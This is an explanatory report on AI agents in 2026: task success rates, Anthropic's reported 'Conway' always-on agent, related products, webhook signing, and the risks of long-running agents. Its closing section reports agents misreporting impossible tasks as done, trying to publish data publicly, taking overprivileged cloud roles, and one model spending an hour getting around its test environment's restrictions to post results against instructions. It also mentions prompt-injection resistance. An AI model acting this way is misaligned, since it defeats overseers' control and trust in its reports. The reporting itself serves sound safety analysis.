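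The growth between March and October was a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, but some of it may not be due to better models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, for instance by learning which requests tend to work. If people stopped assigning hopeless tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model. People who trust an agent more may also start giving it harder work, which would lower the success rate.

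#### Which tasks succeed

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. A training run can last for weeks, but each check is probably short and mostly independent of the last. Code for running a model efficiently has many parts that must work together, so writing it involves long chains of dependent steps, and a mistake in one part may only show up later in another.

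TechRadar introduced Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, with the line that agents "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks. This is a misreading, because the other 25% covers only tasks that agents completed without human help, and some of the rest succeeded after a person stepped in. The distinction matters because many successes need such help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers OpenAI's previous report in September, gives the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful ones had needed at least one human intervention.

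An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon can still be very useful to a researcher. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, and employees of a company that makes such agents may like them more than most people do. But the researchers also use the agents heavily. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 800 times the price of the earlier $3 sample job on GPT-6 Astra. For researchers at the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000.

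eWeek pointed out that OpenAI had not shown that more agent running time led to a matching increase in scientific results. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power than before.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been out for only a few weeks by early December. They were the top two on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, but both were among the six models that fell short in Hong's test of real work.

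Most of METR's evidence about Anthropic's models concerns Mythos, the company's line of models with restricted access. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with its existing tasks. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

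Five months later, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced together with Fable 5.2, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results a computer or a clear rule can check. METR based this judgment on the model's strong performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR still thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

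METR found in its November update that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning helps explain the difference, because a computer can check a bug fix quickly, while it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

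Critics disagree with METR about how much the improvement on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam argues that the gap between progress on checkable tasks and progress on ordinary work is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short time to measure a trend, especially when researchers may be changing which tasks they delegate. But if he is right, a future model could double its time horizon on METR's tasks while its users get much less than twice as much work out of it.

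## What was Conway, and how would it have worked?

Judging by its unfinished interface, Conway was meant to start work in response to events such as a failed test or a new message. METR and OpenAI, by contrast, evaluate agents by giving them a task. Nearly all the direct evidence about Conway comes from TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features in software that companies have already put online. The site's first report on Conway appeared on 1 April 2026, according to TechBriefly (2026).

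### What TestingCatalog saw and what it guessed

TestingCatalog found a new option in Claude's sidebar that would open a separate web page for a "Conway instance". The page had three areas. Chat was a normal conversation view, Search seemed to involve experimental keyboard shortcuts, and System contained the settings. Most of what people later wrote about Conway is based on the System area.

Under Extensions, users could add tools, interface tabs and "context handlers" by dropping in .cnw.zip files. TestingCatalog didn't explain the handlers, but the name suggests small programs that decide what information the model receives. Another part of the settings listed connected programs and the tools they offered, with a switch to let Claude's Chrome extension connect directly to Conway. A third part covered webhooks, web addresses that other services call to report an event. It mentioned public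 addresses that could wake the instance and had a switch for each service.

In its second report, TestingCatalog added that Conway would check a cryptographic signature on each webhook call and reject unsigned ones. The table separates what the site found in the software from what it concluded.

| Part of Conway | Found in the interface or code | TestingCatalog's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate page | A sidebar option and the phrase "Conway instance" | A standalone environment, not another chat view |
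| Extensions | Settings for tools, tabs and context handlers; .cnw.zip files | Outside developers could build and share add-ons |
| Chrome | A switch connecting Claude in Chrome to Conway | The agent could do multi-step work on websites alone |
| Webhooks | Public addresses that wake the instance; later, signing with a secret key | An always-on agent, mainly for businesses |
| Claude Code and notifications | No label or setting quoted | The instance could probably run the one and send the other |

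None of the reports describes Conway completing a task. The first report includes a 16-second recording labelled as Conway, but a company can build a settings page long before the software behind it works.

Later reports suggested that Anthropic was still developing Conway. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic develops managed 24/7 Agent for Claude mobile apps too* (2026), from 10 April, describes traces of Conway in the Claude iPhone app, behind a hidden switch that Anthropic could turn on later. By 21 April, according to TestingCatalog's *Anthropics works on its always-on agent with new UI extensions* (2026), the app had a full settings page where users would be able to choose the model, set permissions, and start or stop the agent's container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs. The site also warned that the name might change before launch.

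TestingCatalog was less consistent about who Conway was for. The signed webhooks suggested to it that Conway was for businesses, while the traces in the iPhone app suggested ordinary consumers. TestingCatalog's *What releases to expect from Anthropic in coming weeks* (2026), published on 31 May, adds that each person would get only one agent. That sounds more like a personal assistant than a group of company bots, but a business could also give one to each employee.

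Anthropic said almost nothing about Conway. In *Anthropic eyes its own version of OpenClaw* (2026), Rachyl Jones of Semafor reports asking Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, whether customers wanted the company to build something like OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform. Smith said they did, but declined to discuss future products. His answer is evidence of demand, but it doesn't confirm Conway.

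*Conway Timeline*, an unsigned blog post from early April, sensibly suggests that Conway was probably a way to package existing features with webhooks and extensions rather than a new technology, because Anthropic already had scheduled tasks, control of a user's computer and conversations that followed the user between devices. If so, Anthropic could also have released the same parts separately.

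### "Cloud code"

TestingCatalog wrote that Conway could run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some April summaries said "cloud code" instead, which sounds like a service for running programs on remote servers but is almost certainly a mishearing.

Speech-to-text software often makes this mistake. In the machine transcript of his interview with Brockman, Kantrowitz lists Anthropic's products as "cloud the chatbot, cloud coer, cloud code". The same site's transcript of another podcast, StationLM's *AI For Humans*, turns Claude Opus 4.6 into "Cloud Opus 4.6". However, the digest at ccm-design-engineer.netlify.app, which covered an April video about Spud and Conway, spells the name correctly.

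The error was hard to notice because Conway apparently would have run in a container on Anthropic's servers, so the code it ran would have been in the cloud anyway.

### Was Conway in the leaked source code?

The name "Conway" probably didn't come from the Claude Code source code that Anthropic accidentally published two days before TestingCatalog's report, although many writers said people discovered Conway there.

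*Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains how the leak happened. Companies usually scramble a program's code before publishing it. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, released on 30 March, included a source map, a file developers use to translate scrambled code back into the original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the source map and posted the decoded code, about 1,900 files with more than 512,000 lines in total. Anthropic told Axios that human error caused the leak and that no customer data had leaked.

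The claim about Conway spread partly through Nate B. Jones, a commentator on AI strategy. In *512,000 Lines of Leaked Code Reveal the Lock-In Strategy*, from Nate's Newsletter, he wrote that Conway was "buried in the Claude Code source". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026), later repeated the claim. The entry adds no evidence, though it can look official.

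Several facts cast doubt on the claim. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* and *Inside Claude Code* both list unreleased features from the leak, and neither list includes Conway. The leaked files belonged to a command-line program, while TestingCatalog showed a page in Claude's web interface and later found traces in the iPhone app. *Conway Timeline* also attributes the name to TestingCatalog's report.

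Jones's account closely matches TestingCatalog's report. *I Analyzed 512,000 Lines of Leaked Code* (2026), a machine-generated summary of his video, lists the same three areas, the same switch for Chrome and the same extension files, which it calls "C&W.zip". It doesn't cite a file or line of code containing the name "Conway". Jones may have read TestingCatalog's report alongside articles about the leak and assumed that both described the same discovery. The name could still appear in the leaked code, and anyone with a copy could check with a text search.

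#### Kairos and autoDream

The leak did reveal a similar project called Kairos, an always-on background version of Claude Code that Anthropic had included in the source but switched off in the published program. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, by Engineer's Codex, describes three tools that Kairos had and ordinary Claude Code lacked. They let it send notifications to the user's phone, deliver files without a request, and follow a project on GitHub so that it could react to code changes. Kairos also kept a daily log of what it had observed and done, which it could add to but not erase.

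At night, a process named autoDream would tidy Kairos's memory by merging duplicates, removing contradictions and resolving guesses. If Kairos had noted on Monday that a slow database might be making a test fail, and on Thursday that a new database had fixed the test, autoDream could replace both notes with one saying that the old database caused the failures and no longer matters. Without this step, the agent might read only Monday's note and investigate a problem that no longer exists.

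Some articles then mixed up Conway and Kairos. MindStudio's *What Is the Conway Agent?* credits Conway with push notifications, GitHub subscriptions and its own extension format. The extension format comes from TestingCatalog's reporting on Conway, the GitHub subscriptions come from accounts of Kairos, and notifications appear in accounts of both. The published evidence is consistent with Kairos being either the part of Conway that did the work or a separate project built by another team.

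### One failed test, from start to finish

An always-on agent is inactive most of the time. In its November guide, Anthropic describes a cycle in which an event wakes the agent, which does one job, saves a record of it and goes back to sleep, using no tokens until it wakes again. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* similarly calls such agents "durable identities, not always-on processes", because the agent's address and stored data remain in place while the program can stop and start.

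The example below uses the parts that TestingCatalog reported for Conway. The reports don't cover how Conway handled the order of the steps, the queue, the memory or the protection against repeated messages, so the example follows general practice for those.

Suppose an online shop keeps its code on GitHub, which runs a set of tests after every change. At two in the morning, an automatic update breaks the checkout page and a test fails. GitHub sends a message to the agent's webhook address with the names of the project and the failed test.

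Without a webhook, the agent would have to keep checking GitHub for new events. If it checked every five minutes and read 5,000 tokens each time, it would read 1.44 million tokens a day, which costs $7.20 at $5 per million, even if nothing broke. A simple script could do the checking for almost nothing and run the agent only when needed, but the agent would still be notified of the failure up to five minutes late.

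#### Checking who sent the message

The webhook address is public, so anyone who finds it can send a message pretending to be GitHub. To let the agent's server reject fake messages, GitHub and the server share a secret, a long random string that the owner enters when setting up the webhook. According to GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries*, GitHub calculates a signature from the secret and the message, and sends it with the message. The server does the same calculation on the message it received and accepts the message only if the two signatures match.

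The calculation is a standard one known as HMAC:

$$\text{signature} = H\big((k \oplus a)\,\|\,H((k \oplus b)\,\|\,m)\big)$$

Here m is the message, k is the secret (padded to a fixed length), and a and b are fixed constants. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ∥ joins them end to end. H is SHA-256, a function that turns any text into 256 bits and is extremely hard to reverse. If an attacker changes "checkout" to "login" in the message, the server calculates a completely different signature, which the attacker can't produce without the secret.

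The outer H prevents an attacker from extending a signed message. If the signature were just H(k ∥ m), an attacker who had seen one valid message could add text to the end and calculate a valid signature for the longer message without learning the secret.

The attacker could also record a genuine message and resend it repeatedly to make the agent repeat its work. A signature alone doesn't stop this, because the copy is identical to the original. Anthropic's *Subscribe to webhooks* describes one solution, for a released product whose webhooks go in the other direction and tell a customer's software what an agent has done. Each message carries an ID and the time as well as a signature. According to Hookdeck's *Claude Managed Agents webhooks*, the signature covers the ID and time too, and the receiver should reject anything older than five minutes. An attacker therefore can't put a new time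 on an old message. A copy sent within five minutes would still pass, so the receiver should also remember recent IDs.

Some services instead have the caller send a secret token with every request, as Anthropic does for calls that start scheduled tasks in Claude Code. This is easier to set up, but anyone who sees a request, for example in a badly protected log, can copy the token and make new requests. With a signature, the secret never leaves either server.

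TestingCatalog's second report mentions a secret key for signing, which fits the signature method. A valid signature shows only that the message came from GitHub unchanged. The message may still quote text that a stranger wrote to mislead the agent.

#### Waking up and fixing the page

Anthropic's guide recommends that once the signature passes, the server store the message in an inbox, usually a database table, until a background program picks it up. The guide advises against starting the agent immediately. If the update broke three tests, three messages might arrive together and start three runs that edit the same file, and a message could disappear if the server crashed at the wrong moment. With an inbox, the program can deal with all three failures in one run and skip duplicates.

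The agent starts this run with an empty context window, so it needs its notes. The leaked version of Claude Code always loaded a short index of its notes, opened longer text files only when the index pointed to something relevant, and could search old transcripts for details. For the broken checkout page, the index might point to a file that says the same test failed in March because a password had expired, so the agent can check the password first. Anthropic's engineers also describe keeping the full record of a session outside the context window for their managed agents, so the model can go back to the events just before a particular action even if a summary left them out.

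Claude Code now reads the error message, finds that the update renamed a field in the order form, and changes two files in a separate copy of the project. The tests pass, but they might not catch a problem like a banner covering the payment button, so the agent also opens the copy in Chrome and tries to buy something. Then it publishes the fix or waits for approval, depending on the permissions the owner set.

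Finally, the agent sends the owner a notification, adds a line to its notes and stops. It might also set a timer to check at nine o'clock whether customers can pay again. The five basic parts in Anthropic's guide are the inbox, memory, timers, permissions and an outbox for results.

Ordinary software can receive the message, check the signature, store the notes and send the notification. A language model is needed to work out what went wrong, repair it and judge the result. Jones expected about a third of Conway's output to be wrong but thought its speed would still make it useful. The summary of his video doesn't explain where that number comes from, and a mistake in a draft email does much less harm than a mistake in a change to a shop's payment page.

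Anthropic thinks such agents have become practical because newer models are better at checking in with the user at the right times, and because long tasks have become cheaper. The company says Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long coding test.

### Would such an agent lock customers in?

Jones's main argument was that an agent like Conway would make it hard for customers to leave Anthropic. Over several months, the agent would learn its user's habits, such as that she always moves her two o'clock meeting on Thursdays, or which messages she answers within minutes and which she leaves for days. She could take her files and emails to a competitor, but there is no standard format for exporting the habits an agent has learned. Her new agent would be "a brilliant stranger" that didn't know her habits, however good its model was.

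He made a similar argument about extensions. Other companies had adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI models to tools, so a developer could offer one MCP tool to users of many agents. Jones argued that a .cnw.zip extension would run only in Conway, but that a store inside Claude could show it to millions of subscribers. He compared this to Android, whose core is open although many apps depend on Google's own Play Services. He expected developers to follow the customers, as they had with phone apps.

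Jones also thought employers would gain more than their staff. If an agent learns how an employee works and the employer owns the agent, the employee loses that help when she changes jobs. He therefore wanted rules on moving this kind of data to be in place before Conway launched. He had some interest in the outcome, since he was promoting OpenBrain, a portable memory for agents.

The part about habits depends on how the agent stores them. TestingCatalog did not report that Conway would build a special model of its user. The leak showed that Claude Code's memory consisted mostly of text files. Any competing model can read a note like "She moves her two o'clock meeting on Thursdays." Two hundred such notes of 30 tokens each would total 6,000 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window. If customers can download the notes, they can take a few minutes to move most of what the agent has learned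 to a competing model.

Users might not have been able to take their notes to a competitor, because Conway's container would apparently have been on Anthropic's servers and the company could have kept the notes there. But competitors have a strong reason to make switching easy, and Anthropic's website has an "Import to Claude" link for bringing in memory. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) describes a way for some customers to run the company's agents on their own systems. This may give them more control over their data, though the agents still use Claude.

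The evidence about extensions is thin too. TestingCatalog reported a new file format, .cnw.zip, and Jones concluded that extensions would work nowhere else. MindStudio also described the format as specific to Claude, although it hedged about what an extension would depend on. A .cnw.zip file could contain an ordinary MCP tool plus a tab for Conway's interface, in which case a developer would only have to replace the tab to make the extension work elsewhere. Nobody outside Anthropic had a specification that could settle this.

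Customers also have alternatives. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) lists nine such agents from different makers by October, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One of them, OpenClaw, works with models from several companies, according to the guide *OpenClaw*, so its users can change the model and keep their notes. But competition helps customers most when they are choosing their first agent, and less after they have used one for a year.

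The media company Every did switch systems. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) summarizes how the company replaced dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines with one shared agent on Anthropic's service. The old agents crashed, lost access to accounts when their login tokens expired, and started their conversations over every day. Every probably had less to lose than Jones's imagined customer, because its old agents remembered so little. It also moved towards the more convenient closed service, as Jones had predicted most companies would. Leaving Anthropic's service after a year or two would be a better test of his argument.

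## Did Anthropic release Conway?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had not released anything called Conway, and it had neither confirmed the project nor announced its end. But it had released several products that together do most of what the April reports described. The closest is Claude Duet, a personal agent that works in the background and starts conversations with its user.

Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps have no entry for Conway between late September 2025 and 6 November 2026. The notes also leave out routines and Managed Agents, two agent products Anthropic launched in April, which weakens the evidence that Conway wasn't released. However, TestingCatalog found Conway's settings in the web and iPhone apps, and the notes cover much smaller changes to those apps, such as break reminders. The dozen newest entries in Anthropic's *Articles* as of 2 December don't mention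 Conway either.

Anthropic would probably have said nothing whether it had renamed Conway, split it up, shelved it or kept working on it, because companies seldom say when they cancel an unannounced product.

According to reports in mid-2026, Anthropic was adding scheduled triggers to Conway, so that the agent could start at a set time as well as when another service called it. If the reports were right, Anthropic was still working on Conway two or three months after the leak.

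Anthropic already offered scheduled tasks before the reports on Conway. Its Chrome extension had offered recurring browser tasks since November 2025, and Cowork had offered recurring tasks since February 2026. In March, two weeks before the first report on Conway, some subscribers also got a "persistent agent thread" that let them manage Cowork tasks from their phones. Cowork originally ran on the user's computer, which limited how "always on" it could be. In July, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, so scheduled tasks could start with no device online.

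### Claude Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a service for developers who want to build an agent without building the infrastructure to run it. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Managed Agents*, describes a harness that Anthropic runs, storage for the agent's state and memory, permissions, and scheduled execution. The service was available by 8 April, a week after TestingCatalog's first report on Conway.

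On that day Anthropic published *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), an engineering article about separating an agent's "brain" (the model and its harness) from its "hands" (the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent's code runs). The session record is kept outside the sandbox, so if a sandbox crashes during a long test, the harness can open a new one, read the record and continue. The first part of the article is titled "Don't adopt a pet", after engineers' term for a server that someone has to repair by hand when it fails.

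The article also argues that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date. For example, a harness might include a reminder to run the tests after every change. Once a newer model does this anyway, the reminder only wastes tokens. If Anthropic runs the harness, it can remove the reminder, and customers don't have to rewrite their agents.

Anthropic kept adding features during the spring. An independent reference page, also called *Claude Managed Agents*, dates memory to 23 April, and "Dreaming" and multi-agent coordination to 6 May. The name Dreaming resembles autoDream, which tidied Kairos's memory in the leaked Claude Code source. Part of Kairos may have reached customers as Dreaming, but the similar names aren't enough to establish that.

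According to Kno2gether's *Run a Scheduled Claude Agent With Zero Infrastructure*, Anthropic added recurring schedules on 9 June. The launch post already advertised scheduled execution, so Anthropic may have announced the feature early or edited the post later. In October, Anthropic published a sample scheduled agent with "six rules for avoiding common failure modes", according to Anthropic's *Articles*.

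#### The self-hosted version

On 12 November Anthropic opened a private beta of a version that companies can run themselves. Companies could already keep the sandbox on their own systems. With the new version they also run the harness and the session history database, and store the agent's credentials. Anthropic says that agents now fix broken builds, test releases and work through lists of bugs without supervision, and that some companies want to run all software with that much access in their own environment.

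The model still runs separately from a self-hosted agent, which sends its requests to Anthropic, to a cloud provider such as Amazon, or through the company's own gateway. If the agent reads a confidential file to fix a bug, the relevant text normally still leaves the company's systems when the model processes it. This may change for some customers, because on 2 December Anthropic announced that companies could use Claude in their own data centres, on equipment that Amazon's cloud business builds and operates. The same day, a version of Managed Agents for Amazon's Bedrock service entered public preview.

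### Claude Code routines

A routine is a saved Claude Code job made up of a written instruction, one or more code repositories, and connections to other services. Anthropic runs routines on its own servers, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed. In July they were still a research preview, so Anthropic could change their behavior and limits.

A routine can start in three ways:

- at a set time, either once or repeatedly, such as every night;
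- when a program sends a request to the routine's own web address, with a secret token;
- when something happens on GitHub, such as a new release or a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

One routine can combine these. A team might have Claude review every pull request when it arrives and check each night for any that nobody has dealt with. In the earlier example of a shop whose checkout test fails at two in the morning, a program could call the routine's address, and Claude Code would look for the cause.

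The guide at claudefa.st compares routines with older automation services such as n8n and Make.com, where an event starts a chain of steps that the user has arranged, and the last step delivers the result. A routine replaces the middle steps with an instruction in ordinary language, which makes it quicker to set up, especially if the input varies a lot. But a fixed chain does the same thing every time and needs no language model, so it is still the better choice for a job like copying each new order into a spreadsheet.

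Routines came out in mid-April. Jeff, who writes the newsletter AI Breakfast, reported them in his 14 April issue, which also covered the leaked OpenAI memo about Spud. So while many newsletters were still discussing Conway, Anthropic was already selling a cloud agent that outside events could trigger.

### Claude Duet

Duet looks more like the product ordinary Claude users might have expected from the Conway reports. It is a separate app for iPhone and Android and also works on the Claude website. Anthropic announced it on 21 October as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans, who had to join a waiting list. Ten days later, *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (Bonifacic, 2026) still told readers to join the list.

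Each morning Duet sends its user a short brief about the most important items in their connected apps. It watches those apps during the day and sends a message only if something needs attention. Users can also give it jobs, from arranging a meeting to building a web app. *Anthropic's new AI agent Claude Duet can work while users are away* (Quasim, 2026) reports that Duet has its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a server) and its own browser, so it doesn't depend on the user's phone or laptop. Duet asks for approval before it sends messages, makes payments or deletes information.

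Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows how this might work for a small café chain opening a branch in Chicago. Duet has filled in the form for a health permit and asks the owner to approve the $640 fee. Once she does, it pays and asks the county for an inspection date. It also tells her that the espresso machine will arrive late, but doesn't ask her to act. The page is an advertisement, so it shows what Anthropic wants Duet to do but not how often it succeeds.

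The subscription price is fixed, but Duet draws on the same usage allowance as the rest of Claude. An agent that reads email all day without being asked could therefore use up some of the allowance its owner needs for other work.

In June, Anthropic had released another agent of this kind, Claude Tag, for groups instead of individuals. It joins a company's channels in Slack, a workplace chat service. Quartz (2026) reports that it can follow the conversation, remember what it learns and act on its own. It was available to customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans.

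### How to build an always-on agent, according to Anthropic

The guide Anthropic published on 13 November is for developers who want to build their own always-on agents, which it defines as "stateful and proactive". A stateful agent keeps information from one session to the next, and a proactive one acts without direct supervision. Many products have only one of these properties. For example, a chatbot with memory is stateful but waits for the user to write, and a program that summarizes the news every morning and then forgets it is only proactive.

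The agent itself works much like any other, but the software around it is different. That software determines when the agent starts running, what information it keeps and how its results reach the user. This fits the impression that Conway was mostly a harness.

Anthropic calls each period of work between sleeps a "run" and the transcript of messages and tool calls a "session". An agent that makes 20 three-minute runs a day is awake for one hour.

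Some agents do run continuously. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) introduces an open-source harness, developed with MIT, in which the agent keeps generating thoughts even when nothing happens. A message from a person joins this stream of thoughts instead of waking the agent. This might produce ideas that a sleeping agent would miss, but the model has to generate tokens all day.

#### The five parts

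Anthropic's five parts are the event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The inbox needs a stored list of events, a handler that adds new events to the list, and a background program, called a worker, that starts the agent. The inbox should also record the status of each event. Events can come from webhooks, schedules or other programs, and the agent can handle them without information about their source.

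Cloudflare warns developers that its agents lose ordinary timers and anything held only in working memory when they go to sleep, so both have to be saved elsewhere. A reminder for Thursday, for example, has to be in a database, where another program can find it and wake the agent.

Suppose an agent with a typical design handles a company's bills, and on Monday a supplier emails one that is due on Friday. The handler adds the email to the inbox as a new event, and the worker marks the event "running" and starts the agent. The agent finds a note in its memory that Lena in the warehouse has to confirm every delivery, so it puts a question for her in the outbox, sets a timer for Thursday morning and saves a note about the unpaid bill. The worker then marks the event "done", and the agent goes back to sleep.

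If Lena answers on Tuesday, her reply becomes a new event and the agent prepares the payment. The permissions determine whether it can pay immediately or has to ask someone. If she doesn't answer, the timer adds an event to the same inbox on Thursday, and the agent reminds her.

Each event's status matters most when something breaks. If the worker crashes on Monday, the email is still marked "running", and another worker can take over after, say, ten minutes. But if the agent had already sent the question before the crash, Lena would get it twice. A common solution is to give each outgoing message an ID based on the event that caused it, and have the outbox send only one message per ID. This is especially important for payments.

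Anthropic reports a 78% cost saving for Opus 5.5 over Opus 5 on a long coding test, compared with 40% on typical work. For the same money, a customer could therefore solve about 4.5 times as many of the long tasks, but do only about 1.7 times as much typical work.

### How the products compare with Conway

The table compares the features that TestingCatalog saw or inferred with the three main products. "Not found" means there is no good evidence of the feature, though it could still exist.

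| Feature | Conway, as reported | Claude Code routines | Managed Agents | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent instance | A "Conway instance" with its own container | Partly: the saved job persists | Yes: stored sessions and memory | Yes: one continuing thread and its own virtual machine |
| Webhooks that wake it | Public web addresses | Yes: GitHub events and an address for each routine | Possible if the developer builds an inbox | Not found |
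| Schedules | Only in later reports | Yes | Yes | A morning brief; schedules set by the user not found |
| Browser | A switch for Claude in Chrome | Not found | Can browse the web | Yes: its own browser |
| Claude Code | Inferred | Yes | Can run code; Claude Code itself not found | Can build web apps; Claude Code itself not found |
| Notifications | Inferred | Not found | Can notify the customer's software | Yes: messages the user first |
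| Extensions | .cnw.zip files with tools, tabs and context handlers | Connectors to other services | Not found | More than 6,000 connectors and plugins; .cnw.zip files not found |

Anthropic's products include every Conway feature except the special extension format, but no single product in the table is known to have all of them. A user who wanted those features would have to combine a routine, for webhooks and coding, with Duet, for the phone app and the messages.

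Having similar features does not prove that any of these products grew out of Conway. Managed Agents and routines cannot simply be Conway under another name, because both were available by mid-April, while TestingCatalog was still finding new Conway settings in the iPhone app on 21 April and expected a release at the end of May. Conway may have used the same technology, however. Duet came out later and, like the agent described in the reports, is a personal agent with its own cloud computer and a phone app. TestingCatalog had also warned that Conway's name might change.

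The design was common by late 2026, so the resemblance is not strong evidence for Duet either. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", which launched on 29 September, three weeks before Duet. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and it searches the user's connected apps in the background for ways to help. One tester's dot found that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. OpenAI also had workspace agents that kept working without a new request, and the ChatGPT app that absorbed Codex in July offered tasks that start on a schedule or after an event. The open-source agent OpenClaw predated the Conway reports, and Fortune (2026) described a user running it on a Mac mini in February. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* explains that when such an agent seems to have an idea unprompted, a timer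 or webhook has usually just started an ordinary run. ClawBeat's October list of nine agents says they commonly have their own computing resources, access to the user's accounts, scheduled or triggered starts and, in some cases, the ability to spend money.

OpenAI's dots fit much of the description of Conway about as well as Duet does, and OpenAI obviously didn't build them from Anthropic's unreleased software. *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent* (Schoon, 2026) presented Duet as a response to dots and to Meta's agent Muse. Anthropic could have built Duet for that reason even if Conway had never existed.

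An unusual shared detail would be much better evidence that Duet and Conway have a common origin than a browser or a schedule, which almost any agent of this kind needs. If Duet accepted .cnw.zip files, for example, or its code still contained the name Conway, that would be hard to explain any other way. Nobody is known to have found either.

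## What can go wrong when an agent works for hours or never stops?

A long-running agent can build hours of work on an early mistake, do things its user did not allow, or follow instructions a stranger planted in something it read. The people who are supposed to catch these failures approve almost everything an agent asks for. There are no known reports of harm from Conway, and the AI-generated OECD entry classifies it only as a hazard, meaning harm is plausible but hasn't happened. The evidence about these risks comes from other agents.

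The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, includes several relevant tests. A perfect score is 1.00, except in the last row, where lower is better.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding accidental destructive actions | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Perfectly undoing its own changes | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserving the user's work while doing so | 0.53 | 0.57 |
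| Asking before a financial transaction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asking before a high-stakes message | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Resisting known prompt injections | 0.998 | 0.963 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 7% | 29% |

GPT-5.5 was therefore more careful with data than GPT-5.4, but easier to trick and, on one test, much less honest about finished work.

### Early mistakes

An agent's output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system, and after ten minutes the agent finds that some customers have no country listed. It guesses that they are American. Over the next five hours it uses that guess to calculate their taxes, write their invoices and create tests for the new system. The tests pass because they rely on the same wrong guess.

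If the context window fills up, the summary may include that the agent filled in the missing countries but omit that it guessed. An always-on agent might also save the guess in its notes as a fact, and every later run would start from it. Unrelated errors also add up over many steps, but here a single error spoils later steps even if the agent carries them out perfectly.

Once someone notices, the agent has to remove five hours of its own changes without touching anything others changed in the meantime. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to do this and tested it on long, difficult coding sessions. The model undid its own changes perfectly about half the time, almost three times as often as GPT-5.4. But it scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work, which presumably means it still damaged or lost some of that work in more than 40% of cases. Saving a copy of the project before each stage of a long job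 is safer, because a person can then restore a known good version without relying on the agent's cleanup.

A false report of success makes an early mistake harder to find. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. According to OpenAI, it did not act deceptively on any of Apollo's other tests of this kind, so the result is not evidence of general dishonesty. The failure is still serious for overnight work, because the user reads in the morning that the job is done and starts another that depends on it. The best protection is a check that the agent didn't write and can't change, such as a company's existing tests.

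### Doing more than the user allowed

Agents often overreach when the permitted way of doing something fails and they try another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped both actions.

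OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work for very long periods, that found an improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they ran into the restrictions on their test environment, but this one spent about an hour getting around them and then submitted the result on GitHub.

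OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record attempts cited it. The leak was a useful idea for training small models, but it could just as easily have been a customer list, and closing the submission would not have kept that private.

In the same post, OpenAI describes the disguised login token that also appeared in July's unverified document about GPT-6. That part of the document was therefore true, but it isn't good evidence of a leak, because 新浪网 relayed the document three days after OpenAI's post. The document's writer could have copied the story from the post.

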